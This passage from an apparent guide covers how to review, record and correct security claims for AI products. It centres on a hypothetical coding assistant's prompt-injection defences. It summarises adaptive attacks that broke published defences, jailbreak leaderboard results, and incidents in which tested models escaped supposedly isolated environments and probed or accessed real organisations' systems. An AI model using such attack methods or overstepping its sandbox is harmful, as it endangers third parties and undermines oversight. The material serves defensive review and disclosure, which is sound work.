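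A list of known weak points helps reviewers decide where to look. The IETF publishes the faults that its reviewers often find. One is calling something "secure" without naming the property meant, such as confidentiality or protection against replayed messages. Another is stating that a document "introduces no new security considerations", which the IETF considers rarely true. A product developer can compile a similar list from its own bug reports. CNCF asks projects to list non-goals that a reasonable reader might believe are in scope. This is also a good test for choosing which non-claims to repeat in the guide.

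Finally, the guide should explain what happens when the reviewer and the developer disagree. In CNCF TAG-Security's process, the project decides the final content of its own assessment, and the reviewers decide the final content of the joint one. Both documents go into the same public folder, so readers can compare them. The IETF's security reviewers cannot block a document, but they may persuade members of the steering group to do so. The reviewer of a revised draft, usually the same person, reports whether each serious problem has been resolved.

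### What an approval asserts

"Approved" could mean that someone read every line of a product or that they installed it and nothing broke. Cargo-vet addresses this ambiguity by attaching every approval to a written criterion. A reviewer who certifies a crate as "safe-to-run" asserts that people can compile, run and test it on their own machines without surprises, such as the crate reading unrelated files, installing software or connecting to untrusted addresses. A reviewer who certifies it as "safe-to-deploy" asserts that it will not introduce a serious vulnerability into production software that handles untrusted input.

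For the stronger assertion, Mozilla also requires reviewers to read enough of a crate to understand fully how it behaves in blocks marked "unsafe", where Rust's usual safety guarantees do not apply, and in code that uses powerful features such as file access. They need not check all of its logic. If a reviewer lets something less than ideal through, they should record it in the entry's notes, so that anyone who later relies on the approval can see what the reviewer concluded and where they used their own judgement.

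The right criterion depends on the use. Mozilla's *Specifying Policies* gives the example of a company that requires "safe-to-deploy" for its product and only "safe-to-run" for an internal tool. The engineer reviewing the coding assistant could likewise approve it for throwaway prototypes and reject it for the company's main product.

An approval also needs to state which version it covers. LWN's *Vetting the cargo* explains that a cargo-vet entry for version 1.0 of a crate covers only that version. Similarly, Nir (2025) reviewed revision 25 of an IETF draft and found it "Ready". The review record shows that the draft has since reached revision 28, so readers can see that the review does not cover the three later revisions.

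For a new version of a crate, a reviewer can examine just the changes and record an approval from one version to the next. That would work for the coding assistant's filter and sandbox, which are ordinary code, but not for the model. Retraining a model for one purpose can also change unrelated behaviour, and a reviewer cannot find those changes by comparing two files of weights, so someone has to run the tests again.

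Cargo-vet can also record a failure. A sample entry in Mozilla's *Recording Audits* marks every version of a crate from 2.0 up to, but not including, 2.3 as violating a criterion. Mozilla expects people to keep every entry unless it turns out to be mistaken, so a crate's later approval doesn't erase an earlier failure. At Fuchsia, Google's operating-system project, a recorded violation overrides any exemption that had let the crate through. Product developers rarely publish refusals beside approvals, so a buyer who sees three approvals should ask how many reviewers declined.

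Fuchsia also limits who may sign off on each criterion. Any trusted developer may certify the two general criteria, but only a specialist group may rate the risk of unsafe code, unless the crate contains none. The coding assistant's guide could divide reviews similarly. A general security engineer can check the sandbox, but judging how well the filter resists an adaptive attacker requires experience with prompt injection.

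When a reviewer finds nothing, the wording of the report matters. CNCF TAG-Security's *TAG-Security and Compliance Security Assessment (TSSA) Process* says reviewers may do a light hands-on test if they have the skills, and it provides a sentence for those who find no problems: "This outcome does not indicate that none exist, rather that none were discovered." It adds that a hands-on test is not an audit and guarantees nothing about the project's security. It also says that the whole assessment looks for design flaws and that vulnerabilities in the code are out of scope.

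That sentence would be more informative if a statement of coverage accompanied it. CNCF expects each reviewer to spend about 10 hours on an assessment and does not require them to read any code. Ten hours of reading documents and ten hours of attempting attacks could both end in "none were discovered", but the second would be much better evidence. A coverage statement should give the hours spent, the versions and components examined, the methods used, and what the reviewer left out and why. The sample USENIX review does part of this by naming the machines, the exact version of the code and the one claim for which the reviewer used a different configuration.

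### Five questions for conference papers

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose five questions for authors who submit papers to NeurIPS, each with an instruction for the reviewer.

| Question for the authors | What the reviewer does with the answer |
|---|---|
| Does the paper make a safety claim about a highly capable general-purpose model? | Alerts the senior reviewer in charge if the authors answer no but the paper contains such a claim |
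| Which disclosure tier applies to each claim, and why? | Checks the written reasons for anything less than public release, and flags an unsupported restricted claim whose wording the authors haven't limited |
| Have the authors provided the prompts, the judge's specification, the scoring rules and the version identifiers under that tier? | Treats the evidence as unsupported if they have not and give no justification |
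| What is the scope of each claim? | Asks for a revision if the scope is missing or vague |
| Do the authors report the uncertainty of every numerical safety claim? | Flags any figure that stands alone, and recommends a revision |

Only authors who answer yes to the first question need to answer the other four, so the form would take most authors a few minutes. In the first year, reviewers would check that the claim inventory and scope statement are present and coherent. They could refer a specialised test of weapons knowledge, hacking or deception to someone able to validate it.

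The questions make omissions easy to notice, but none covers whether the test supports the claim. Authors could answer all five correctly for the invented paper described earlier, whose title credits refusal training even though the testers had relaxed the model's refusals. A peer reviewer might notice the mismatch, but the form wouldn't prompt them to look for it.

A developer who borrows the list should add a sixth question: what result would have disproved the claim, and could this test have produced it? The coding assistant's 97 public templates fail even without the filter, so testing with them could not have disproved a claim about the filter.

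### How a guide can mislead

A developer bases the guide and the tests on the same understanding of the product, so anything the developer overlooked is likely to be missing from both. Suppose nobody at the company has considered that an attacker could hide an instruction in a file's name, which the assistant reads whenever it lists the project's contents. The inventory then has no claim about file names and the guide has no check for them, so a reviewer could follow the guide carefully and never test one.

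Singer (2015), then at Apple, suggested a way to look for such gaps. He asked whether the questions in an early version of the W3C questionnaire would have revealed the "link visited" exposure, a well-known leak that let websites work out which other pages a person had visited. A developer can similarly test the guide's checks against past attacks on similar products. If the checks would have missed most of those attacks, they will probably miss new ones.

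The organisers of ACSAC, a security conference, adapted their 2026 guide for artefact reviewers from their 2025 guide and another conference's process. Reusing a guide saves work and gives reviewers familiar instructions, but any check missing from the original will also be missing from the new guide unless someone adds it.

W3C ends its questionnaire by asking, "What should this questionnaire have asked?" The question is worth copying, though a reviewer who has just answered 21 others may struggle to think of something new. A better way to find what the guide missed is to reserve time for unguided attack before the reviewer reads the list of weak points. CNCF's reviewers also ask members of a project's community how they deploy the software and how an attack would affect them, which gives reviewers information that the project didn't select.

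An outsider could draft the guide instead. Volunteers have used projects' public documentation to write some of the self-assessments in CNCF's collection. Volunteers don't share the developers' habits of thought, but they can misunderstand the product. CNCF TAG-Security's *Security TAG Reviews* cautions that the project team may not have checked these self-assessments. The coding assistant's developer could ask an outsider for the draft and then correct only its factual errors.

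Another problem is box-ticking, because reviewers who face a column of yes-or-no questions soon learn which answers let them finish. W3C tries to prevent this among specification authors by telling them not to paste their answers into the specification, and to justify any statement that a feature has no security impact. The sample USENIX review has a mark for "yes, but has issues" and gives an explanation after most marks. For a product review, the simplest protection is to ask for something the reviewer could get only by doing the check, such as the command they ran and its output.

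### The coding assistant's guide

The developer writes its guide for an engineer at a customer's company, who has a trial account and the public reproduction package but not the three confidential templates. It reads:

This guide covers model snapshot 2.1, filter 1.4 and sandbox 1.2 on a programmer's own machine. It assumes an attacker who controls the text of a web page, knows how the filter works and can revise the page after each attempt. Reviewers should work on a disposable virtual machine that holds no real passwords, keys or customer code.

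| Claim | Evidence | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The assistant took no unauthorised action on 1,000 hostile pages | Logs and text for 970 pages; a security firm's report on the other 30 | Recalculate the result from the logs, then try pages of your own |
| 2. The sandbox blocked 20 connections to unapproved addresses | Script and log | Rerun the script, then try other kinds of connection |
| 3. The defences are adequate for a preview in projects with no live passwords or keys | Claims 1 and 2, our list of six limits, and our reasons for accepting the remaining risk | Compare the limits with how your programmers will use the assistant |

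**30-minute check**

1. Compare the version numbers and file hashes with those in the package (5 minutes).
2. Run the sandbox script. All 20 connections should fail. Approve one of the addresses and run the script again. That connection should now succeed, which shows that the script works (10 minutes).
3. Run the scoring script on the sample log, in which we planted one unauthorised action. The script should find it (5 minutes).
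4. Run ten of the public pages. Each log should list every command, file change and connection (10 minutes).

If a step fails, tell us before you go on. If all four succeed, you are ready for the one-day check, but you do not yet have grounds for approval.

**One-day check**

1. Attack the assistant in any way you like, before you read the weak points below. Write some pages with the filter and sandbox off until the model follows them, then run those pages with both on (3 hours).
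2. Replace the model with a script and try connections unlike our 20, such as numeric addresses, name lookups, and redirects from an approved site to an unapproved one (2 hours).
3. Confirm our published limits, for example that a script can change project code and that the filter does not scan a package's README (1 hour).
4. Run one page from each of the 97 public templates (1 hour).
5. Write your report (1 hour).

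**Do not approve if**

- a command reaches an unapproved address
- the assistant runs commands without the sandbox and does not warn the user
- the scoring script misses the planted action
- your programmers would get different versions or settings from those above
- your programmers would use the assistant in projects that hold live passwords or keys

Our disclosed limits include hidden instructions that change only project code. We recommend recording how many of your pages caused such a change and deciding whether your programmers' code review is good enough to catch it.

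Our evidence has four known weak points. None of the 970 public pages hijacks the model even with the defences off, so a clean run on them is weak evidence that the filter works. All 20 of our connections were of one kind. We tested only in English. Nobody has measured how often users miss planted code.

In your report, you should choose "approved", "approved with conditions", "not approved" or "could not complete". You should also give the hours you spent, the versions you reviewed, what you tried and what you left out, and list any disagreements with us in your own words. Your approval covers those versions and the uses you name, and it does not mean that the assistant prevents prompt injection. We would also like to know what this guide should have asked.

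The three unguided hours could produce better evidence about the filter and sandbox than the developer has. If the engineer writes ten independent pages that hijack the unprotected model, and none succeeds with the defences on, the upper bound on the success rate for such pages is about 26%, compared with 63% from the developer's three templates. Repeated revisions of one page would count as a single trial, but a success would be more informative because a real attacker would also keep revising.

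A buyer might object to the treatment of project code. The developer decided that a disclosed limit shouldn't stop approval, and it has an obvious interest in that decision. An engineer who finds that eight of ten pages plant code in the project can reasonably refuse the product, even if the developer disclosed the limit. The guide allows this, but before the review begins, a company using it should write its own list of findings that would stop approval.

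### Testing the guide

The developer should find out whether the guide helps. W3C's questionnaire and secartifacts' guide contain advice and examples but no figures on whether reviewers who use them find more problems. Mirkovic and colleagues studied artefacts that had already passed review, but they did not compare guided reviewers with unguided ones, so their study cannot show how much a guide helps.

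A small trial could make that comparison. The developer plants ten faults in a copy of the product, five that the guide's checks should reveal and five that they don't cover. Twelve engineers then spend a day each with the product, six randomly assigned to use the guide and six to use only the ordinary documentation. Someone outside the team that wrote the guide should choose the five faults that the checks don't cover, because the team can't plant what it has overlooked.

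If the guided engineers find more of the first five faults and about as many of the other five, the guide is helping. If they find fewer of the other five, the guide is steering them away from those faults, and the developer should give more of the day to unguided attack. A test with twelve engineers can detect only large effects. If five of the six unguided engineers find a fault and only one of the guided engineers does, the one-sided p-value is 0.04. With ten faults to compare, one such result could easily be chance. The developer should decide in advance to compare how many of the first five faults, and how many of the other five, each engineer finds, and should treat differences on single faults as suggestions for the next version of the guide.

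## Correcting a claim after release

A reviewer's approval covers the versions and evidence that existed on the day of the review. Both go out of date, but the announcement stays online and people keep quoting it. A developer therefore needs a way to notice when a published claim no longer holds and to tell the people who relied on it.

### Twelve defences and a stronger attacker

In 2025, Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original papers. Evaluations of such defences usually rely on fixed lists of known attacks or on automated attacks not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead used programs that propose inputs, score the results, revise the most promising inputs and try again. They chose the method they thought most likely to work against each defence, and also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked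 by hand.

| Kind of defence | Defence | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% for each |
| Extra instructions in the prompt | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training on known attacks | StruQ | Every case tested |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
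| Separate filter | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% for each |
| Separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Secret check that the attacker supposedly cannot know | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
| Secret check that the attacker supposedly cannot know | MELON | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

The earlier measurements may have been accurate, but it was a mistake to conclude from low attack success rates that a defence is robust. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate for the fixed attacks in a public benchmark. Nasr and colleagues ran that benchmark's fixed attacks against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and also saw rates as low as 1%.

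A claim about adaptive attacks should state how much effort went into them, because an adaptive test can still be too weak. Data Sentinel reported that its defence missed almost none of the adaptive attacks tried against it, but a stronger attack got through every time.

The new rates come from benchmarks that differ between defences, so PIGuard's 71% doesn't show that it is better than the others. The automated attack on the filters also received each filter's confidence score, which a real attacker might not see. But the human contestants had less information and still collectively broke every defence on a subset of scenarios, where the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

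The coding assistant's filter is of a type that failed in these tests, although nobody attacked filter 1.4 itself. Its developer would not need to reword claim 1, which already says that the templates were fixed. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, and the developer could describe its own filter the same way.

### A leaderboard and a minimum standard

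The result of a single re-test also goes out of date. The research organisation FAR.AI plans to repeat its tests as companies release new models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) report the first results, from June and July 2026, for models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. They looked for universal jailbreaks, defined as those that work on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

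They started from 67 accessible jailbreak techniques, most adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A program assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. They first tested each attack on eight requests per area. Attacks that succeeded on at least half were tested on 24 more, and those that did so again were tested on the full set of 72.

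| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The zeros are null results. By the formula used earlier for the coding assistant, no successes in 1,000 random attacks gives an upper bound of about 0.30% on the success rate. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so as a rough guide, about 300,000 working combinations could remain. In a sample of 600 human-labelled responses, the scoring also missed 23.6% of real successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes, so the counts for the two weaker models are probably too low.

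FAR.AI turned the same techniques into its *Minimal Standard for Safeguards*, version 1.0. The standard requires reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards that prevent any known or easily found version of these jailbreaks from reliably getting usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyber attacks. Timm and colleagues say that a model that fails lacks state-of-the-art security, but passing does not guarantee that a model is secure.

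The standard leaves out attacks that adapt to the live model, the kind that broke the 12 defences. The tests covered chat but not agents, and nobody checked whether the harmful answers were accurate. Some of the chemistry and explosives requests could have legitimate uses. The dollar figures assume the attacker has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating what a criminal would pay.

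FAR.AI will revise the standard, so a developer that claims to meet it should name the version and the date. Without those details, the claim "Meets FAR.AI's standard" could become false after a revision, even if the product hasn't changed.

The tests also show why a result for one model doesn't carry over to its successor. With expert attacks, Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more, so a developer that had tested only biology would have reported an improvement.

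### When the test set is wrong

In February 2026, OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench, a benchmark of how well AI agents find, fix and exploit flaws in smart contracts (programs that hold and move money on a blockchain). It contains 120 vulnerabilities from 40 audits. Its scores support claims about a model's skill, not its resistance to attack, but the same kind of error could affect either kind of claim.

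OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, reviewed part of the benchmark and concluded that at least four vulnerabilities labelled high-severity cannot be exploited. One supposed attack fails because it depends on a number wrapping round when it falls below zero, and the contract's programming language stops the program instead. An agent would lose marks for correctly finding nothing wrong there and gain them for repeating the original auditors' mistake.

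OpenZeppelin also argues that models may have memorised many of the answers. The benchmark draws mainly on public audits from 2024 and 2025, and some of the best-scoring models were trained on data up to May or August 2025. Turning off web access during the test doesn't remove what a model learned in training. The reviewers therefore concentrated on audits from after August 2025, where they found the four errors.

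OpenZeppelin sells audits and is developing its own AI tools, so it has an interest in the benchmark's reputation. But it gives a technical reason for each of the four items, which another auditor can check. The four are about 3% of the 120 items, and the true share could be higher because the reviewers did not examine every item.

EVMbench's developers reported that AI could exploit 72% of the benchmark's vulnerabilities and detect about 45%. Researchers at BlockSec, a security firm, then retested AI agents with more configurations and more recent incidents. According to The Block's *'Replacing humans is not close'*, they found that EVMbench's results may have overstated how far AI can replace human auditors.

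OpenZeppelin wants benchmark maintainers to have a defined process for reassessing disputed items. That process should also give the test set a new version number whenever an item changes. Anyone who kept their logs could then recalculate an old score, and readers could see when two scores come from different versions.

### Test environments that were not isolated

Test records can also be wrong about where a test took place. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations.

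The prompts in those tests described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular, an outside firm that ran the test environment, had misunderstood each other, and the machines could reach the internet. The models mostly mistook the real systems they found for part of the exercise.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber tests that day. It had identified all three incidents by the next day, notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July. The earliest incidents dated from April. The two organisations it had reached had not noticed anything.

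In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In a later post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it added that they were not only operational issues and acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Its corrections included explicit boundaries in prompts, a process for verifying that a sandbox is sealed, and monitoring that can intervene during a run.

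OpenAI reported a similar fault in Irregular's tests of its models. The tests were meant to be isolated, but a misconfiguration gave them access to the public internet. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, OpenAI explains that one invented target had the same name as a real domain, and that the model attacked the real website by mistake. In a separate case at the UK's AI institute, the testers had deliberately enabled internet access, so the description of the environment was accurate even though the agents' behaviour caused problems.

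Meta and Google were also affected. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular told all four companies about the issue in late July and that each company disclosed it separately, with Google last. For weeks, outsiders could not know how many companies one faulty environment had affected.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* sets out the firm's findings, the measures it has taken and its plan for a white paper on running such tests securely. SC Media reports that the firm fixed the problem, notified affected parties and described further work on documenting set-ups, sharing forensic evidence and rechecking environments.

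The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* points out that Irregular did not give the total number of incidents or say whether it had notified the outside organisations affected. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told the publication that the post had no dates, no named owners for the fixes and no criteria that outsiders could use to verify them.

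The published accounts also disagree. CTech reports Irregular's explanation that the incident began in a single test scenario, for which its engineers had invented a company name that turned out to be real. But Anthropic describes three incidents, each in a different scenario, only one of which involved a matching name. Irregular may have counted causes and Anthropic events. A table listing each incident's date, scenario and cause would have resolved the discrepancy.

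The Record contrasts Irregular's post with the British institute's report on its own incidents. That report named the models, gave the number and nature of the incidents with timestamps, and committed the institute to an independent review.

A fix can also fail. In October 2026, the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs was testing agents when they probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) recounts that Trajectory redirected the agents to a local copy, but that they returned to the live site twice. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that the agents accessed no private data. Both organisations published accounts, which Neely notes no regulator required. Epoch proposed that evaluators obtain consent before a test, monitor it and report fully afterwards.

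"The test environment is isolated" is itself a security claim, and developers can test it the way they test a sandbox. Before each batch of tests, a script running in place of the model should try to reach a few outside addresses that the tester controls. If any attempt succeeds, the tests should not start.

### A record of every run

Anthropic was able to find six runs among 141,006 because it had kept the transcripts. A customer of an outside evaluator may have no such records, so if it learns months later that some of the evaluator's environments were faulty, it may be unable to tell whether its own tests used them.

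A commentary in SC Media proposes that evaluators produce a dated record of every run. It would list the version of the harness or environment, the network access actually in effect, the permitted targets, the model and its safeguards, whether customers shared the system, and where to find the stored evidence. For the coding assistant's test, the record might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run and date | Batch 17, 12 February |
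| Harness and environment | Harness 3.2, test project 1.0 |
| Network access, as measured | A script outside the sandbox tried three addresses we control; all three attempts failed |
| Targets | Offline copies of 1,000 pages; no live sites |
| Model and safeguards | Snapshot 2.1, with filter 1.4 and sandbox 1.2 on |
| Shared systems | None |
| Evidence | Log 17, kept for five years; hash in the release package |

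The network entry has to come from a measurement. If the evaluators in the summer's incidents had copied it from their plans, it would have read "no internet access" and repeated the error. The script also has to run outside the sandbox, because the sandbox would block the script's connections and hide a fault in the surrounding environment.

The SC Media commentary proposes adding two contract terms. The first would require the evaluator to notify a customer of a serious fault in any environment used for that customer's runs, even if another customer's test revealed it. The second would let the customer ask for all its past runs to be checked against the faulty configuration.

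Such records help only with faults in something the evaluator recorded. If an unrecorded operating system version caused the fault, someone would have to reconstruct the history by hand. The records take little effort to produce, though, since a harness can write most of the entries automatically. Suppose the coding assistant's developer discovers in May that harness 3.2 never checked for deleted files. The developer can list every run that used that version, rescore the logs and find out which claims need to change.

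### Keeping a release correct

The developer gives each claim in its inventory a version number, a publication date and a status. A claim is "current" until something calls it into question, and then it is "under review". After the review, it is current again if it is unchanged, "corrected" if the wording or a figure has changed, or "withdrawn" if the evidence no longer supports it. A claim about a version that customers can no longer get is "expired", even if it is still true.

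The developer should decide before release which events will trigger a review:

| Event | Effect on the claim | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New model snapshot | The old result gives little information about the new model | Repeat the tests; do not copy the claim to the new version |
| Changed settings or components | The scope statement no longer matches the product | Repeat every test that the change could affect |
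| New family of attacks | The measurement stands, but the defences may no longer be adequate | Test the new attacks, or list them as untested |
| Fault in the harness, scoring or environment | The measurement may be false | Mark the claim "under review" at once, find the affected runs, then rescore or repeat them |
| Faulty test items | The count may be wrong | Remove the items, recalculate and publish both figures |
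| Outsider reports a successful attack | The claim may be false or incomplete | Confirm the attack and publish it with the original result |

The inventory should also record which claims depend on others. If claim 1 or claim 2 changes, for example, claim 3 should be reviewed again, even if nobody has challenged it directly.

Regular reassessments, which AISI's principles already call for, catch changes nobody has noticed, but they are too slow to rely on alone. Timm and colleagues began testing the latest public models from four companies in the last days of June, and by the week of 13 July they had newer models from three of them to test. The coding assistant's developer could schedule a review of each claim at least every three months.

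A correction belongs on the same page as the original claim, above it, with the date and the old wording still visible. If the developer silently edits the page, a buyer who relied on the first version cannot see what changed, and if the correction appears only in a later blog post, people who follow an old link will miss it. For the twelve broken defences, someone who reads only the original paper will see the near-zero rate without learning that the defence was later broken, unless the paper now includes a note.

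The developer also has to reach people who won't visit the page again, including customers, reviewers whose approvals cite the claim, outside teams that downloaded the package, and journalists who quoted the announcement. The developer can collect addresses when people install the product or download the package, and offer a feed for everyone else. The US government already requires something similar for ordinary vulnerabilities. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* requires cloud companies to determine when a vulnerability is likely to affect federal customers and to report its status to all necessary parties.

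The developer can publish every correction on the page but email only the people whose version or use is affected, because customers would soon stop reading the emails if they got one for every small change. A withdrawal should go to everyone on the same day.

### VEX and what carries over to AI

Software companies already have a format for telling customers whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. Most programs contain components that other people wrote. When researchers find a flaw in a component, scanning tools flag every product that includes it, even if the product never uses the faulty part. Customers then ask each supplier whether its product is affected.

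A supplier can report whether a vulnerability affects its product in a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) document, which customers' tools can read automatically. The document lists the product and version, the vulnerability, usually by its number in the public CVE catalogue, and one of four statuses. The supplier must explain a "not affected" status and tell customers what to do about an "affected" one. The document has its own date and version, so the supplier can change the status later.

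| VEX status | What the supplier is stating | How the coding assistant's developer might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Not affected | The flaw cannot be exploited in this version, for a stated reason | "Sandbox 1.2 does not include the faulty library." |
| Affected | Customers should act | "Snapshot 2.1 follows some instructions that a page splits between paragraphs. Review every code change." |
| Fixed | This version contains a fix | "Filter 1.5 joins paragraphs before scanning and caught 48 of 50 new test pages." |
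| Under investigation | The supplier does not know yet | "We are testing filter 1.4 against a newly published attack and will report by Friday." |

The developer can use VEX unchanged for the sandbox and the filter's code. For attacks on the model, the developer can adopt VEX's fixed list of statuses, its use of exact versions and its requirement to give a reason. The status "under investigation" is especially useful because it lets a developer respond on the first day without guessing.

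The other statuses fit a model less well. A supplier can show that a faulty library is absent, but "not affected" by a jailbreak usually means only that some number of attempts failed, so the statement should include that number. "Fixed" has the same weakness. The new filter in the table still missed 2 of 50 pages, so the developer should give the test result beside the status.

Naming the attack is also difficult. A specific flaw in an AI product can receive a CVE number, but a new style of jailbreak that works on many models usually doesn't fit the CVE catalogue. MITRE ATLAS, mentioned earlier, classifies attack techniques, but "prompt injection" is much too broad a category for a yes-or-no answer about whether a system is affected. Until a more detailed list exists, the developer can publish a hash of a confidential test set and report the system's status against that set.

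### The coding assistant's correction

The outside team that saw four successful attacks in 1,000 pages has sent the developer its logs. All four pages came from one of the three confidential templates, which the team had received under an agreement not to publish them. Each attack changed code in the open project. The difference from the developer's own clean result could be chance, but the developer publishes the correction without waiting to find out:

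> **Correction to claim 1, 14 May.** This notice corrects our release of 2 March, for model snapshot 2.1 with filter 1.4 and sandbox 1.2. We reported that the assistant took no unauthorised action on 1,000 web pages containing hidden instructions. An outside team has run the same pages on the same versions, and four of the attacks succeeded. All four came from one template, and each changed code in the open project. None sent data to an unapproved address. Our test result has not changed, but we ask readers not to quote it without the outside team's. Counting each template as one trial, we gave an upper bound of 2.95% on the success rate of attacks like these. The same calculation on the outside team's result gives about 4.7%, which replaces our figure. It does not cover attackers who revise their pages to get past our filter. Claim 2, about the sandbox, is still current. Claim 3, that the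 defences are adequate for a preview in projects with no live passwords or keys, is under review because it relied partly on claim 1. We will announce our decision by 28 May. We ask preview users to check the code changes the assistant has made since they installed it, especially in sessions where it read web pages. We also ask anyone who approved the assistant for their organisation to check whether their decision relied on our original result. We and the outside team are each running the four pages another 50 times to find out whether our set-ups differ, and we will add the results here, whatever they are. The team's report is linked below, and we did not edit it. The template remains confidential because it may work on other products.

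The developer puts the notice above the original announcement and sends it to preview users, everyone who downloaded the package, and the security firm that reviewed the confidential templates. The firm saw no successes when it ran the same template's ten pages, so it may want to add a note to its own report.

It would be untrue to write "we have further strengthened our protections following feedback from researchers", as a marketing department might prefer, because the developer has not changed the filter. That wording would also leave out the four successes. If the developer releases filter 1.5 in June, the new version will need its own inventory entry and a new test. The correction to version 1.4 should stay on the page, because some customers will still be using that version.
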